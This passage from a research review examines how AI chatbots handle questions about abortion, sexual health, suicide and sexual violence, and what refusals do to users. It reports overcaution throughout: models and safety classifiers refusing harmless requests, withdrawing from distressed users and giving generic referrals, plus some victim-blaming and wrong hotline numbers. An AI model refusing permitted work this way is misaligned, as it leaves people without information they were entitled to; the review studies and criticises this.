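To check that this was not chance, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to repeat some pages another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused a page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had previously repeated that page. The model seems to be close to the point between refusing and complying on that page, so two people making the same request on the same day could get different results.

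Texas legislators passed a bill that week letting private individuals sue people who distribute abortion medication. OpenAI had not announced a policy change, and the timing may be a coincidence. Dai and colleagues present the link as speculation.

Asking a model to repeat an encyclopedia page is also very different from asking whether a pill is safe. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 70% of its refusals, a reason that would rarely apply to an ordinary question. AI Watchman is therefore better at detecting changes than at measuring what users experience.

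### Questions about sex

No research from these years on refusals of sexual health questions matches the scale of the 30,000 replies about suicide. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, 2025), which tested four models in April and May 2025, describes systematic research on how models handle sexual content as scarce. Of its 32 prompts, 20 asked for romantic or sexual role-play and only eight for information, and the published scores cover only the role-play. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20 role-play requests, including one about watching a sunset, but refusing role-play is very different from refusing to explain contraception.

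In tests, AI models have answered medical questions about sex. *The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the medical system OpenEvidence on a small set of invented patients. All three correctly identified the main reasons a patient should not take a particular contraceptive and suggested suitable alternatives. *Generative AI Chatbots as Digital Adjuncts for Sexual Health Information* tested four chatbots on questions about sex between men after treatment for prostate cancer. All four answered, but some of their links to support groups were wrong.

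These studies were designed to assess the quality of answers, and their prompts were clinically worded. A sixteen-year-old's question about a split condom, written in slang, is a harder test. The available evidence suggests that mainstream models now seldom refuse clearly medical questions about sex, but nobody knows how often they refuse questions worded the way teenagers write.

There is more evidence of uneven treatment for non-medical prompts about abortion or sexual minorities. In an experiment in *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), for example, models answered a survey about abortion while playing women of different backgrounds. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, refused to answer as 61% of the women without a high school education but only 4% of those with some college. Some of its refusals described the prompt as involving a minor, so age may explain part of the gap. The experiment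 did not test real users, but if a similar pattern held for them, the women with the least access to other information would be turned away most often.

In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), models refused 42% of sensitive survey questions about LGBTQ people, the highest rate of any topic. When they answered these questions, they were reasonably accurate, so they often refused questions they could have answered.

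### Why models refuse safe messages

Some over-refusal begins with training, in which developers show the model many harmful requests with refusals as the correct replies. If most of the training examples that mention suicide or sex end in refusal, the model can do well in training by learning to refuse the whole subject. It can do this without learning to distinguish asking how to help a friend from asking how to cause harm, which is harder, unless the examples also include many safe requests that use the same words. The form of the examples may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which aims to reduce false refusals, compares training replies that explain why a request is harmful and place the refusal sentence at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.

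Among models trained this way, safer ones tend to refuse more harmless prompts. OR-Bench, an earlier test of over-refusal that Zhang and colleagues used as their starting point, found a correlation of 0.88 (1 would be perfect) between how safe models were and how often they refused harmless prompts. The relationship is strong, but better training examples could weaken it.

A model that has learned to recognize a sensitive subject, but not to tell harmful questions about it from harmless ones, will react to any question that resembles a harmful one. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) gives an example in which a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, how to use dating apps for casual sex. The model declined, saying it could not engage with explicit sexual content, although the question contained none. It then advised the user to be careful on dating platforms but did not explain how.

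Classifiers make the same mistake for a different reason. Any company that uses one has to choose the risk score at which the classifier stops a message. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 messages mention suicide and 100 of them are operational requests. A strict threshold might catch 95 of the 100 and wrongly stop 5% of the others, which is 495 safe messages. A looser one might catch 85 and wrongly stop 1%, or 99 safe messages. The strict threshold catches ten more operational requests but also stops 396 more safe messages.

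Safety classifiers sometimes flag harmless text. Dai and colleagues found that the one OpenAI offers developers flagged as violent a biographical passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Pages about teenagers were among those it flagged most often. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) reports that in August 2024, a Gemini model's safety settings blocked about a third of the experiment's prompts mentioning sexual and other social minorities. The prompts contained no abuse or sexual content, but they named groups that abusive messages often name.

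A false alarm does less damage if the user still gets an answer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers looked for requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* examines how this affected ordinary health questions. Its introduction also notes that independent tests of medical AI have mostly checked whether models are too permissive, and have rarely measured how often they decline safe questions. This imbalance is a likely cause of over-refusal, because it gives developers an incentive to reduce the error that has a published score.

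Companies also have to consider lawsuits and bad publicity. The full title of *The Goldilocks Zone*, a study of how five AI tools answered searches related to suicide, frames the problem as balancing risk to the user against risk to the institution. The institution faces more risk from a harmful answer than from a refusal. A grieving family may sue over a harmful answer, but someone who never learned that emergency contraception was available is unlikely to trace the pregnancy to a refusal.

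It is hard to prove that this fear causes particular refusals. GPT-5 declined to repeat Wikipedia's page on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations that followed those against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, because the allegations "could be defamatory". Dai and colleagues connect such refusals to "collateral censorship", in which a company suppresses lawful speech to avoid any risk of liability. But they warn against taking a model's stated reason as the real one. A model can cite defamation because its training rewarded such explanations, even if something else made it refuse.

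Written rules are better evidence of a company's intentions. In February 2026, the magazine Mother Jones reported, based on leaked documents, that Meta had barred its chatbot from discussing abortion with minors. KFF Health News' *Sex, Abortion Are Taboo Topics For Meta Chatbots, Leaked Papers Show* summarises the report, which Meta disputes.

Specialist services can be cautious too. SARHAchat, a chatbot designed to inform rural young adults about sexual health, has rules that detect urgent needs, including emergency contraception and concerns about abortion. According to *Trust-Centered Design and Feasibility Evaluation of an AI-Enabled Conversational Health Tool*, it then explains that it cannot assess or diagnose, and refers the user to a clinician or another resource. A referral makes sense for someone who needs a prescription, as long as the chatbot also tells them that time is short.

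### When someone says they are suicidal

Most of the 30 questions about suicide asked for information. Goel and colleagues studied disclosures, where over-refusal seems to be more common and the reasons for it are easier to examine. They used 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 posts from a collection for detecting self-harm on social media, and 243 posts about self-harm from X. They gave each post to eight models in four ways:

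- alone
- with a label describing its content
- with instructions that clinicians had written on how to respond
- with both the label and the instructions

When the models received the posts alone, three of them accounted for nearly all the refusals. Depending on the collection, Phi-4-mini from Microsoft failed to engage with 21% to 28% of posts, Llama-3.1-8B with 9.5% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini with 3% to 7%. These figures include replies that offered only a referral or generic text. The other five models, including Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, almost always engaged. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B are small models that people can run on their own computers, so their rates should not be applied to leading chatbots, but they matter for people who use cheap apps built on such models.

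The internal signal that the researchers had learned only from generic harmful and harmless requests helped predict these refusals. In random pairs of one post that Llama-3.1-8B refused and one that it engaged with, the signal was stronger for the refused post 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the collection. The range for Phi-4-mini was 73% to 90%, and chance would give 50%. Further experiments indicated that the signal helped cause the refusals. This is direct evidence for the surface resemblance explanation, at least in these two models.

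Refusals fell sharply when the model was given labels describing the posts. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on the Reddit posts dropped from 12.9% to 1.2%. The labels for those posts came from a classifier that looked for themes such as loneliness, self-hatred and feeling like a burden. In the other two collections, the labels only marked the post as concerning self-harm.

But the replies did not become safer. The table shows how often the AI judge found at least one fault in a reply to a Reddit post, for the four models where the label made a statistically significant difference.

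| Model | Post alone | Post with label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 56.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7% | 64.4% |

No model improved significantly on these posts, and in some cases one fault replaced another. Given the information that a post from X concerned self-harm, Gemma-3-27B overlooked the person's own words about half as often, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 14% to 63%. Across the models, the inaccuracies included irrelevant or unreliable support services and unnecessary advice to escalate. A model that has learned to associate suicide with hotlines may give a hotline number even when it has no correct one. Suppressing refusals alone did not make replies safer either.

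The clinicians' instructions, which set out three levels of concern, worked much better. In a crisis, the model should put immediate safety first and connect the person with crisis services and people they trust. At the middle level, it should acknowledge the distress, ask directly about safety and encourage the person to seek support. At the lowest level, it should engage warmly without treating an ordinary bad day as an emergency. The instructions also told the model to support the person, not to diagnose or treat them.

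These instructions alone significantly reduced the share of faulty replies in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and collection, and also reduced refusals among the models that refused most. Instructions and labels together reduced the share in all 24. On the Reddit posts, it fell to between 1.9% and 3.3% for every model. Most of that improvement came from the instructions, so the models seem to have needed guidance on how to respond more than help understanding what they were reading.

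The improvement may be smaller than the scores suggest. Judges based on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored every reply for both refusal and risk. They did not know which model had written a reply or what instructions it had received, which guards against favouritism. But the instructions called for acknowledgement, safety checks and support, and replies with these features are likely to score well on a checklist for supportive replies. Some scores may therefore have risen more than the replies improved for the reader. The researchers did not ask the people who had written the posts what they thought of the replies. Each model also replied only once, so the results don't show how it would have handled a second message.

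## What does a refusal do to the person who receives it?

Researchers know more about how often chatbots refuse people in distress than about what happens to those people next. Users have described how a refusal felt in surveys and interviews, and clinicians and others have examined the wording of replies. Some chatbot replies only refer people elsewhere, and older research looked at what people do when a website or a counsellor does the same.

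### From expectation to aftermath

Tang and colleagues surveyed 53 people in the United States in August 2025. Of these, 32 used chatbots for mental health support and 21 were mental health professionals. The researchers then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals, and divided the experience of a refusal into five stages:

- what the person expects from the chatbot beforehand
- what triggers the refusal
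- how the chatbot words it
- where it sends the person for help
- what the person does afterwards

Expectations affected how much a refusal hurt. One man had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend, partly because of newspaper articles about people who talked to chatbots. When it would no longer discuss a subject with him, he was angry and sad, and felt he was "losing a friend". Another user thought of the chatbot as a tool but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it refused to help during an online argument.

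Some refusals came from a misunderstanding. One man, chatting about getting older, remarked that a single drink now made him tired, though he could manage a couple when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. The reply made him feel that the chatbot was no longer on his side, and he began to worry about what would happen to the things he had told it. A needless refusal can make someone less willing to confide in the chatbot later, when it might matter more.

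The survey also asked people to rate example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as neutral.

| Ratings | Average |
|---|---|
| By users | 3.64 |
| By professionals | 4.07 |
| Short-term effect, both groups | 3.49 |
| Long-term effect, both groups | 4.07 |

These averages are close to neutral, so they do not show that refusals are harmful on average. The gap between users and professionals is small enough to be due to chance. But ratings varied widely within each group (standard deviations of 1.92 and 1.70), so some people thought a refusal was clearly harmful and others thought it was clearly helpful.

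Only 13 of the 32 users had received a refusal while seeking support. All 32 rated written scenarios that the researchers took from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so the ratings may be too negative for refusals in general. They may also be too mild, because reading about a refusal is easier than receiving one.

The better long-term ratings fit what some users said in interviews. The man who had lost a "friend", and who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened sooner. Another user came to accept that the refusal was only a precaution, but still felt that nobody could help. A third switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, which gave at least some guidance.

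One professional said her clients are often angry when she has to call for emergency help against their wishes, but she can work to regain their trust over the following weeks. She doubted that a chatbot could do the same.

### Withdrawing without refusing

A chatbot can also avoid a topic without openly refusing to discuss it. One woman in Tang and colleagues' study said blunt refusals made her feel ashamed, but she preferred them to gentler replies that changed the subject in the middle of friendly paragraphs, because with a blunt refusal she at least knew what had happened.

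In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of withdrawal in OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model released by the Allen Institute for AI in April 2025. In July 2025, 43 therapists and trainees chatted with it while playing fictional clients. Each client had seven messages to send, each revealing one more risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness, a past attempt or a stressful event. The order varied between clients. The therapists checked 829 replies for five things that clinicians would expect in any good response.

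The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone. It named a specific service in 41% of replies and invited the client to keep talking about the problem in only 14%.

Invitations also became rarer as the conversation went on. The estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% when a client mentioned past self-injury in the first message, and 0.8% when the same disclosure came in the seventh message, after six others. The model openly acknowledged the risk more often in later messages, so it seems to have detected the danger while doing less to keep the person talking.

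The disclosures may not have caused this. Every new message added a risk factor, so the effect of more disclosures cannot be separated from the effect of a longer conversation. Equally long conversations about something harmless would have helped to tell them apart. The results also come from only one model, and therapists played the clients, so nobody in the study could feel abandoned.

More invitations to keep talking might not always be better, either. Clinicians value them because continued conversation with a therapist can lead to treatment. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Engagement-Optimized Care* that the incentives behind general-purpose chatbots favour engagement over users' well-being. A chatbot that ended every reply with an invitation could keep a lonely person talking to it when they would be better off calling a friend.

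### Blame in the wording

When models refuse, they usually object to the request on ethical or legal grounds. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* analysed 3,200 replies from 16 models to 200 harmful requests. (A few of the 16 were the same model with its reasoning mode on and off.) The models refused in 77% of cases. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical or legal objection, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the system's own rules and 1% said the model was unable to help.

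Yet some of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted refusals to give the system's limits as the reason. One praised Replika, a companion app, for apologising that it was still learning how to talk about a topic. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those released in early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer.

Refusals about suicide and self-harm expressed sympathy and regret more often than refusals on any other subject in the study, and condemned the request least often. Even so, about 40% of them described what the person had asked for as wrong or harmful. People who harm themselves often feel ashamed already, and British clinical guidance tells staff not to be judgmental. One professional in Tang and colleagues' study feared that a person who already felt hopeless would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Someone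 who has just disclosed a sexual assault might conclude the same.

The 40% figure is based on roughly 220 refusals, because only 15 of the 200 prompts concerned suicide or self-harm. All 15 were harmful requests that a model should decline, so the study can't show how models word a refusal to a worried friend. An AI judge labelled the replies using a broad definition of condemnation. A reply that called self-harm destructive could count, though many readers would take that as concern. The researchers did not ask anyone how the refusals made them feel. But some refusals expressed care and did not condemn the request, which shows that a model can decline without passing judgment.

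### When the reply is a phone number

Many refusals end with a crisis line number. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, asked 53 American adults (not the same 53 people as in Tang and colleagues' survey) to describe a mental health crisis in which they had turned to a chatbot. Most were satisfied with the conversation, and 60% went on to do something clinicians would encourage. About a fifth used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, about a fifth sought professional care, and about a fifth talked to a friend or relative.

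None of the 53 people reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot repeatedly told them to. One person said the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". This made them increasingly frustrated, and they then went to sleep.

Some people may still follow a chatbot's referral. The researchers recruited people who use AI in a crisis, and more than half had never tried a helpline. Only four described themselves as actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot. The survey asked an open question about what people did next, so someone could have called a helpline without mentioning it.

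Still, these are the kind of people who receive referrals from chatbots, and their reasons for choosing a chatbot help explain the result. A third were afraid that other people would judge them, and about a quarter did not want to burden anyone. Giving them a phone number does little to address either concern, since they would still have to talk to another person. Some users had more specific objections. A woman in Tang and colleagues' study avoided 988, the US crisis line, because a call might bring the police to her home. The service had checked her location during an earlier call, which she felt was an invasion of privacy.

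### Do crisis lines help those who call?

Crisis lines probably help, although the evidence is weaker than their reputation suggests. Ajmani and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation as evidence that the US line reduces callers' immediate risk. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviews 24 studies, nine of them on telephone lines, but not all nine measured whether callers became less suicidal, and one looked at whether callers went on to use mental health care. Some callers might also have felt better later without calling. Randomised trials could show how much the call itself helps, but an earlier review, *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, found only two.

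Newer evidence comes from 988, the short national number that the United States launched in July 2022. Vishal Patel and colleagues compared suicides among people aged 15 to 34 with the number expected from earlier trends, according to HealthDay's *Launch of 988 Lifeline tied to drop in suicides in teens* (2026). AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) gives a total of 35,529 deaths to the end of 2024, 11% fewer than the 39,901 expected.

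Suicides fell by 18.2% in the states where answered calls to the 988 line had increased most, compared with 10.6% in states where fewer people took up the service, as one would expect if the line saves lives. But the fall in the low-uptake states was nearly as large as the national one, so much of the decline may have had other causes. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Launch of 988 hotline linked with drop in suicide deaths among teens* (2026) notes that the researchers could not be certain that 988 was the only cause.

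### How many people follow a referral?

The value of a referral also depends on whether people act on it. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study of 654 callers to the US crisis line in 2006 and 2007 whom counsellors had referred to health care. About two weeks later, 41.9% had followed the advice. Callers who were already in treatment were more likely to have done so (76.7%) than those who were not (26.1%). The reviewers thought the study had a high risk of bias. The callers had also talked to a trained person first, unlike someone who receives only a number from a chatbot.

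A closer comparison is the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline, where about 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts. Around 70% have scores that indicate severe suicidal thoughts, yet fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tried to raise that figure. They asked 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts why they did not expect to contact the helpline. The most common answer was that their problems were not serious enough. Half then received a message that addressed their own reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, while the other half received the site's usual advice.

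The tailored message made no difference to how many people clicked the link to the helpline. Among those who finished the trial, 33.1% of people who received it clicked, compared with 35.7% of those who received the usual advice. Readers of the tailored message did say they were slightly more likely to get in touch later.

In both groups, about a third of these reluctant people clicked the helpline button, a striking share given how few visitors normally look for the contact page. It may have helped to be asked about their reluctance, or to finish on a page with only two buttons, one to leave and one for the helpline. The trial was not designed to test this, and people who volunteer for research may be more cooperative than most. Because the helpline is anonymous, the researchers also could not check who went on to call after clicking.

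Search engines have shown helpline numbers above their results since about 2010. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, examined suicide-related searches on Bing and Google in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan. They found no sign that the notices did harm and no clear effect on what people searched for later. The search records would not show whether anyone called the number directly from the notice.

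People searched more for prevention information afterwards if their first results had included more pages about preventing suicide. The link between these pages and later searches about methods was much weaker. This was not an experiment, so the people who saw those pages may have differed from the start. Still, it suggests that useful information can lead people to look for more prevention information, which a phone number alone does not.

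Briefly describing the service may also help. In two studies described in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, people clicked on advertisements for help more often than is usual in the advertising industry, even though the page probably already showed a helpline banner. One possible reason is that the helpline advertisement had room to explain that the line was anonymous and open at all hours. The Dutch result suggests that such explanations may have only a limited effect.

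### Wrong numbers

A person who is ready to call a crisis line still needs a number that works. A reporter for The Verge tested several chatbots, and Character.AI, Claude and DeepSeek all gave US crisis lines, though some added a few international numbers or asked for the reporter's location. A US number may be useless to someone in the UK or India, and they may lose time finding that out. An outdated number would cause the same problem, but there seems to be no reliable count of how often chatbots give one.

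Developers have reasons to include a crisis hotline number whether or not anyone calls it. Scienceline (2026) reports on a test that graded 29 chatbots' responses to suicidal messages partly on steps such as suggesting a crisis hotline. A chatbot can do well on that criterion even if none of its users ever call. Including a number is easy and may save someone's life, but a reply that contains only a number offers nothing to the large share of people who will not call.

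### The missing study

None of these studies followed people after a refusal and measured whether they harmed themselves or found help. The studies by Tang and colleagues and by Ajmani and colleagues relied on what people remembered. The analyses of replies involved no real users, and the research on referrals did not involve chatbots. It is therefore unknown whether refusals raise the risk of self-harm, lower it or leave it unchanged.

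Comparing people who were refused with people who were not would give the wrong answer, because messages that sound more dangerous are more likely to trigger a refusal. The refused group would probably do worse even if the refusals did no harm. Random assignment would solve this. No ethics committee should let researchers turn suicidal people away at random, but when a question is safe to answer, researchers could randomly assign people to get either a referral alone or a referral plus a useful answer. A developer could also release a less restrictive version of its model to randomly chosen users first. Such experiments are possible. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock randomly assigned users of the mental health app Koko in a trial meant to increase the use of crisis services.

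Help-seeking would be much easier to study than self-harm. If 30% of people who receive only a referral contact a friend, a doctor or a helpline within a week, and a fuller answer raises this to 40%, a trial with about 360 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 2% of people who receive only a referral harm themselves in the following month, and a fuller answer reduces this to 1.5%, a trial would need nearly 11,000 people in each group to have the same chance, a number that probably only a large developer could recruit.

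The researchers would also need the exact text of each conversation, with the user's consent, because a blunt refusal, a change of subject and a phone number with nothing else may have different effects. They would have to record whether the person had asked for information or disclosed suicidal thoughts. They would need a way to track people who stop responding. The Dutch trial was meant to take less than ten minutes, and 37% of participants left before the end. Someone who gives up on help after a refusal may be unlikely to answer a survey about it, so the researchers would also need permission to check medical records.

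## What do survivors of sexual violence need to know, and do chatbots tell them?

Some medical care after a rape works only if it starts within a few days. Survivors also ask less urgent questions, such as whether what happened counts as assault, but the first answer may affect whether they ask anyone else. Chatbots respond to a plain statement of rape much better than phone assistants did in 2016, but researchers have mostly tested chatbots on clear cases, and few studies have examined the help they give after an assault.

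### Care that cannot wait

According to CDC (2025), the US public health agency, people should take the first dose of HIV prevention medicine ideally within 24 hours of exposure and no later than 72. The full course lasts 28 days. The agency recommends an HIV test first, but says clinicians should not delay the first dose while waiting for laboratory results. The World Health Organization's care pathway, reproduced in IPPF's *Sexual and gender-based violence*, has the same 72-hour limit and also covers injuries, other sexually transmitted infections and mental health.

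The limit for emergency contraception is longer. WHO (2017) recommends offering it to girls within 120 hours (five days) of a rape that could lead to pregnancy. *Clinical Management of Rape and Intimate Partner Violence in Emergencies* (2025), a WHO toolkit for training health workers, advises offering emergency contraceptive pills to all women after a rape. It describes the pills as safe for girls, including some in the early stages of puberty.

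A forensic examination collects evidence such as DNA from the body and clothes. The time limit depends on the place and the type of assault. Many US services collect evidence up to five days after an assault, and some British ones up to seven. The table shows what these limits would mean for a woman raped at 11 pm on a Friday.

| Care | When it should happen | Her deadline |
|---|---|---|
| HIV prevention medicine | Ideally within 24 hours, at most 72 | Monday, 11 pm |
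| Emergency contraception | As early as possible, within 120 hours | Wednesday, 11 pm |
| Forensic examination | Often within 5 days in the United States | Often Wednesday, 11 pm |

Suppose she asks a chatbot for help on Sunday evening, and it tells her only to see a professional. She might reasonably book an appointment with her own doctor for Tuesday. By then she can still take emergency contraception, though it will probably work less well, but it is too late to start the HIV medicine. The risk of HIV from one assault is usually low, but she has lost the chance to reduce it because the reply did not mention a deadline. She may also have washed away evidence she would have wanted to keep.

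Some survivors avoid hospitals because they think they would have to talk to the police. US states that receive certain federal grants under the Violence Against Women Act must provide free forensic examinations even to adults who do not want to take part in an investigation. In England, adults can go to a sexual assault referral centre without contacting the police. The rules are often different for children, because many health workers must report abuse. If a user says only that someone was raped, a chatbot can therefore explain that care may be possible without a police report, but a more definite answer depends on the person's age and location.

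### Who asks a chatbot

One widely useful figure on survivors' use of chatbots is hard to check. Holden (2026), in *Intentional By Design*, wrote that at least one in four people in a US survey were using AI chatbots to help process their experiences. The survey had 645 participants, 259 of whom were survivors. Holden works for Our Wave, a charity for survivors of sexual harm.

These numbers match a survey that Laura Sinko and Kayleigh Izzo of Temple University ran in 2025 for the National Sexual Violence Resource Center (NSVRC). But the published report, NSVRC's *Bridging the Gaps* (2026), does not mention AI. Sinko is also Our Wave's director of research, so the figure may come from unpublished answers. "One in four" may refer to all the participants or only to survivors, in which case it would mean about 65 people. Sinko and Izzo also recruited through social media and online research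 platforms, where they were probably more likely to find chatbot users. The figure suggests a good number of survivors use chatbots, but it is not a reliable estimate of how many.

The published results help explain why a survivor might choose a chatbot. Survivors named shame or stigma (52%), fear of disclosure (51%) and cost (46%) as barriers to seeking help, and just over half felt that their experience "wasn't serious enough". Some 17% of survivors, and 35% of the general public, did not know of any local services. Participants cared most that digital resources be anonymous and available at any hour.

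In the same survey, 64% of survivors had also sought professional support. *The Use of AI Chatbots in Domestic Violence and Sexual Assault Contexts* (2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, includes an interview with a social worker who said that survivors mostly used chatbots alongside counsellors and lawyers. However, a social worker is unlikely to meet survivors who have told only a chatbot.

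### How other people react

Mayer, Peterson and colleagues interviewed 51 people in the United States for *What Survivors of Sexual Violence Want When Disclosing Their Experiences*. Of the 37 who had told someone about the assault, 81% had told a friend, 68% a relative, 41% a health professional and 14% the police.

Studies have found more distress and shame among survivors who were blamed or whose decisions others tried to control. Bad reactions also made some survivors reluctant to tell anyone else. Some studies linked supportive reactions to fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress, but others found no difference.

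These studies show a correlation, so they do not establish how much of the later distress the reactions caused. Someone who is already in great distress may remember a clumsy remark as cruel. Some kinds of assault may also cause more distress and attract more blame. Survivors also respond differently to the same behavior. Some felt hurt when a friend tried to take over their decisions, while others found it helpful.

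Many of the people Mayer and colleagues interviewed wanted to hear that the assault was not their fault and to get support for whatever they decided to do next. They disliked pity, highly emotional reactions and advice they had not asked for. One woman recalled a friend telling her that what had happened was technically rape, before she was ready to accept it. A chatbot that immediately gives the assault a legal label could also do so before the survivor is ready.

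In NSVRC's focus groups, one survivor described a blanket refusal after a disclosure during treatment: "They said we don't talk about that here." It is unknown whether such a reply hurts as much from a chatbot as from a person.

The dislike of unrequested advice seems to conflict with the need to mention urgent care. In *Functional Support from AI*, Monselise, Young and colleagues (2026) showed people aged 18 to 24 different kinds of chatbot replies to realistic scenarios. In the scenario about sexual abuse, participants preferred practical guidance to every other kind of support, including emotional support. But choosing a reply to a scenario is different from receiving one after an assault, and people may also want practical help from a chatbot and comfort from a friend. In any case, a chatbot can mention a 72-hour deadline without telling the survivor what to do about it.

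### From phone assistants to chatbots

In 2016, Miner and colleagues tested four phone assistants with statements such as "I was raped". Only Microsoft's Cortana referred the user to a hotline, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues, 2026). The others offered a web search or gave an irrelevant reply, such as saying they didn't know what the user meant. Siri and Google Now gave concerned replies to statements about suicide, so their developers had apparently prepared them for suicide but not for rape.

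In a 2023 study, Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT almost the same statements, adding "can you help me?" to each. It answered all three with evidence-based information and included referrals in two. But the answers required a reading level between ninth grade and the end of university, which could make them hard for a frightened fifteen-year-old to read.

Marcantonio and colleagues reviewed 40 studies of AI chatbots and partner or sexual violence. Most were about building specialist chatbots, while 13 tested how existing assistants and chatbots replied. The newer general chatbots usually answered direct questions about consent and violence accurately. In one study, ChatGPT-3.5 correctly judged whether a story described partner violence about 91% of the time. It occasionally had trouble with sexual assault, and it was less consistent in suggesting practical steps such as a safety plan.

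The review gives a good picture of an earlier generation of chatbots. The researchers searched in August 2025 for studies published up to January of that year, so today's models are missing. Only four of the 13 studies asked about help after violence had happened. The studies' researchers wrote most of the prompts, and survivors rarely judged the replies.

Survivors' real questions may be vaguer. In one test, a researcher told Snapchat's My AI about having had sex that "didn't feel okay". The chatbot responded sympathetically and suggested talking to a trusted friend or a professional. The reply contained no errors, but it didn't mention HIV medicine, which someone in that situation might have only a day left to start.

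Marcantonio and colleagues gave four models a story in which a boy forces sex on a girl, and asked what she should do. In the published excerpts, ChatGPT said it was not her fault, and Gemini advised telling a trusted adult and raised the possibility of legal action. None of the four excerpts mentions medical care, although the full replies may have. A test that scores only empathy and recognition of abuse would not detect such an omission.

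Specialist chatbots do not necessarily do better. The Princeton thesis compared answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and four chatbots for survivors, including the US National Domestic Violence Hotline's Ruth, with the guidance expected of a trained advocate. The chatbots fell short of that standard, and some gave insufficient information or improper help. This was a small project by one student, so it cannot rank the chatbots, but it used a more demanding test than whether a chatbot recognises rape.

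There is even less evidence on what happens to users afterwards. In one exception, young women who used ChattyCuz, a South African chatbot with games and quizzes about relationships, reported less partner violence three months later. That is encouraging for prevention but doesn't show whether a general chatbot helps survivors reach a clinic in time. Our Wave is designing a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in which survivors would help judge the replies. Holden notes that no validated test of this kind exists yet.

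### Blame in less clear cases

Chatbots are worse at judging consent when the facts are less clear. One study in the review compared four models' judgments of stories about sex with those of experts on sexual violence. The models agreed with the experts when a person in the story had plainly consented or refused. When someone was drunk, or gave in to sex they did not want, the models often called the sex consensual while the experts saw possible coercion. Survivors of such assaults may be especially likely to ask whether their experience counts as sexual violence, and a wrong answer could persuade them not to seek care.

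Rape myths are false beliefs that excuse an attacker or blame the victim, for example for what she wore or drank. *Reproduced by the Machine* (Peleg-Koriat and colleagues, 2026) looked for these myths in replies about intimate images shared without consent. According to *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), the study varied the survivor's involvement, the length of the relationship and how much the images exposed.

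The researchers gave ten scenarios to four models, according to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education platform. All four models put most of the blame on the person who had shared the images. Grok 3's replies were closest to rape myths, particularly in the more complex scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the least likely to blame the victim. Claude 4 Sonnet often declined to respond to scenarios with a high degree of exposure because of its content restrictions.

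A model that declines to respond avoids blaming the survivor but doesn't explain how to get the images taken down. If real conversations follow the same pattern, people with the most explicit images in circulation would be the least likely to get help. All four models now have successors, so this may have changed.

These results are compatible with the review's more favourable findings. Most direct questions about consent have a textbook answer, and a model can give that answer but still treat a woman as partly responsible because she took the picture herself. The review's finding of general accuracy is therefore least reassuring for survivors who already blame themselves.

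People make these mistakes too. In another study from the review, Israeli teachers and GPT-4 read the same five stories, four of them about sexual abuse. GPT-4 identified online grooming as abuse, but only 16.3% of the teachers did. Unlike GPT-4, some teachers also partly blamed victims. The comparison is rough because it uses so few stories, but it suggests that a pupil whose chatbot refuses to discuss grooming will not always get a better answer at school.

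### When a child describes abuse

Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026) reports that 27% of the children in its US survey had experienced an online sexual interaction. Of these, 15% had confided in a chatbot or asked one for guidance, compared with 7% of children who had been bullied or made uncomfortable online. The 15% is only about 40 children, so the true share could be quite different. Nearly half of the children who had told no one about the interaction said they were embarrassed and worried about being judged.

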